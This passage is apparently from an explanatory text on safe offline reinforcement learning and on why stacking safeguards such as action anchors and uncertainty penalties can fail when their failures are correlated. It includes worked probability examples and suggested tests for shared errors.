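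Li and colleagues state this condition in their safety result. A pessimistic policy stays in safe states with high probability if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy always stays within the data. They tested this on Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe robot control, by deleting every recorded step that incurred a safety cost. The resulting policies generally incurred low safety costs, except on tasks that involve moving in a circle. However, deleting unsafe steps can also delete examples of recovery, so a robot that gets into trouble may not have learned how to get out of it.

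Planning ahead helps if the agent can still avoid a dangerous situation. When a safety driver takes over just before a collision would occur, the recording contains the normal-looking actions that led up to that point but not the collision. An anchor on individual actions permits those actions. A pessimistic method that plans ahead avoids them because it assigns a low value to outcomes missing from the recording. Planning ahead gives no such advantage when something outside the agent's control, such as a brake failure, creates the danger.

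Some of the agents described earlier ask for help, but this works only if there is time to wait. A car traveling at 100 km/h covers about 140 meters in the five seconds a person might need to take control. Stopping may be no safer than continuing, so developers have to prepare a safe fallback before the agent needs one.

### Why combining the methods may not be enough

Engineers often rely on several safeguards so that an accident requires all of them to fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many failure modes are common to several of them.

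For two safeguards that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p).

If each method fails with probability p = 0.1, the probability that both fail is 1% when the failures are independent. It nearly doubles to 1.9% when the correlation ρ between failures is 0.1, and rises to 5.5% when ρ is 0.5.

Independence is not enough if the methods are combined badly. In the three-action example, adding the penalty to the anchored objective does not let either method rule out an action on its own. When the reference takes C 30% of the time, the combined policy still takes C 14% of the time, although the penalty alone would avoid it.

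A stricter rule would exclude any action that the reference takes less than 5% of the time or whose standard deviation exceeds 0.5, then choose the remaining action with the highest estimate. This rule chooses B and earns 0.70 in the original example and after either change alone. After both changes, C passes both tests, so the rule chooses it and earns −5. The rule also blocks good actions that are rare or hard to estimate, so it gives up performance to protect against cases where only one method fails.

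### Checks for dependence

Li and colleagues suggest training policies on deliberately wrong rewards as well as the true one. If a policy trained with a reward of zero everywhere behaves much the same, the data are determining its behavior, and an improved reward model may change little. They propose scoring how favorable the data are by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between it and the worst return from a policy trained on a wrong reward. If the best return is 100 and the worst wrong-reward return is 80, the score is 5. Calculating the score requires measuring true returns, so developers would need a simulator or another trustworthy test.

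Comparing models can reveal the errors they share, but only if the models are different enough. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) estimated how much models agree beyond what the difficulty of the questions explains. When it compared only OpenAI models, they did not seem correlated, because the method attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. Adding a wider variety of models exposed the correlation. A developer checking an ensemble of reward models for shared errors should therefore include some with different pretraining and, if possible, a different architecture.

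Uncertainty estimates need to be tested separately. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on models that approximate engineering simulations, notes that developers must check by experiment whether ensemble members disagree on unfamiliar inputs. For example, developers can withhold one type of situation from training and see whether disagreement rises there.

Developers can also measure joint failures directly by testing both safeguards on actions known to be harmful. Suppose the anchor and the uncertainty penalty each fail to flag 100 of 1,000 such actions. If their failures were independent, about 10 actions would get past both. If 60 do, the correlation between the failures is about 0.56. The test is most informative when the harmful actions come from people who had no part in choosing the training data, because the developers' own examples may leave out the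 same cases as the data.
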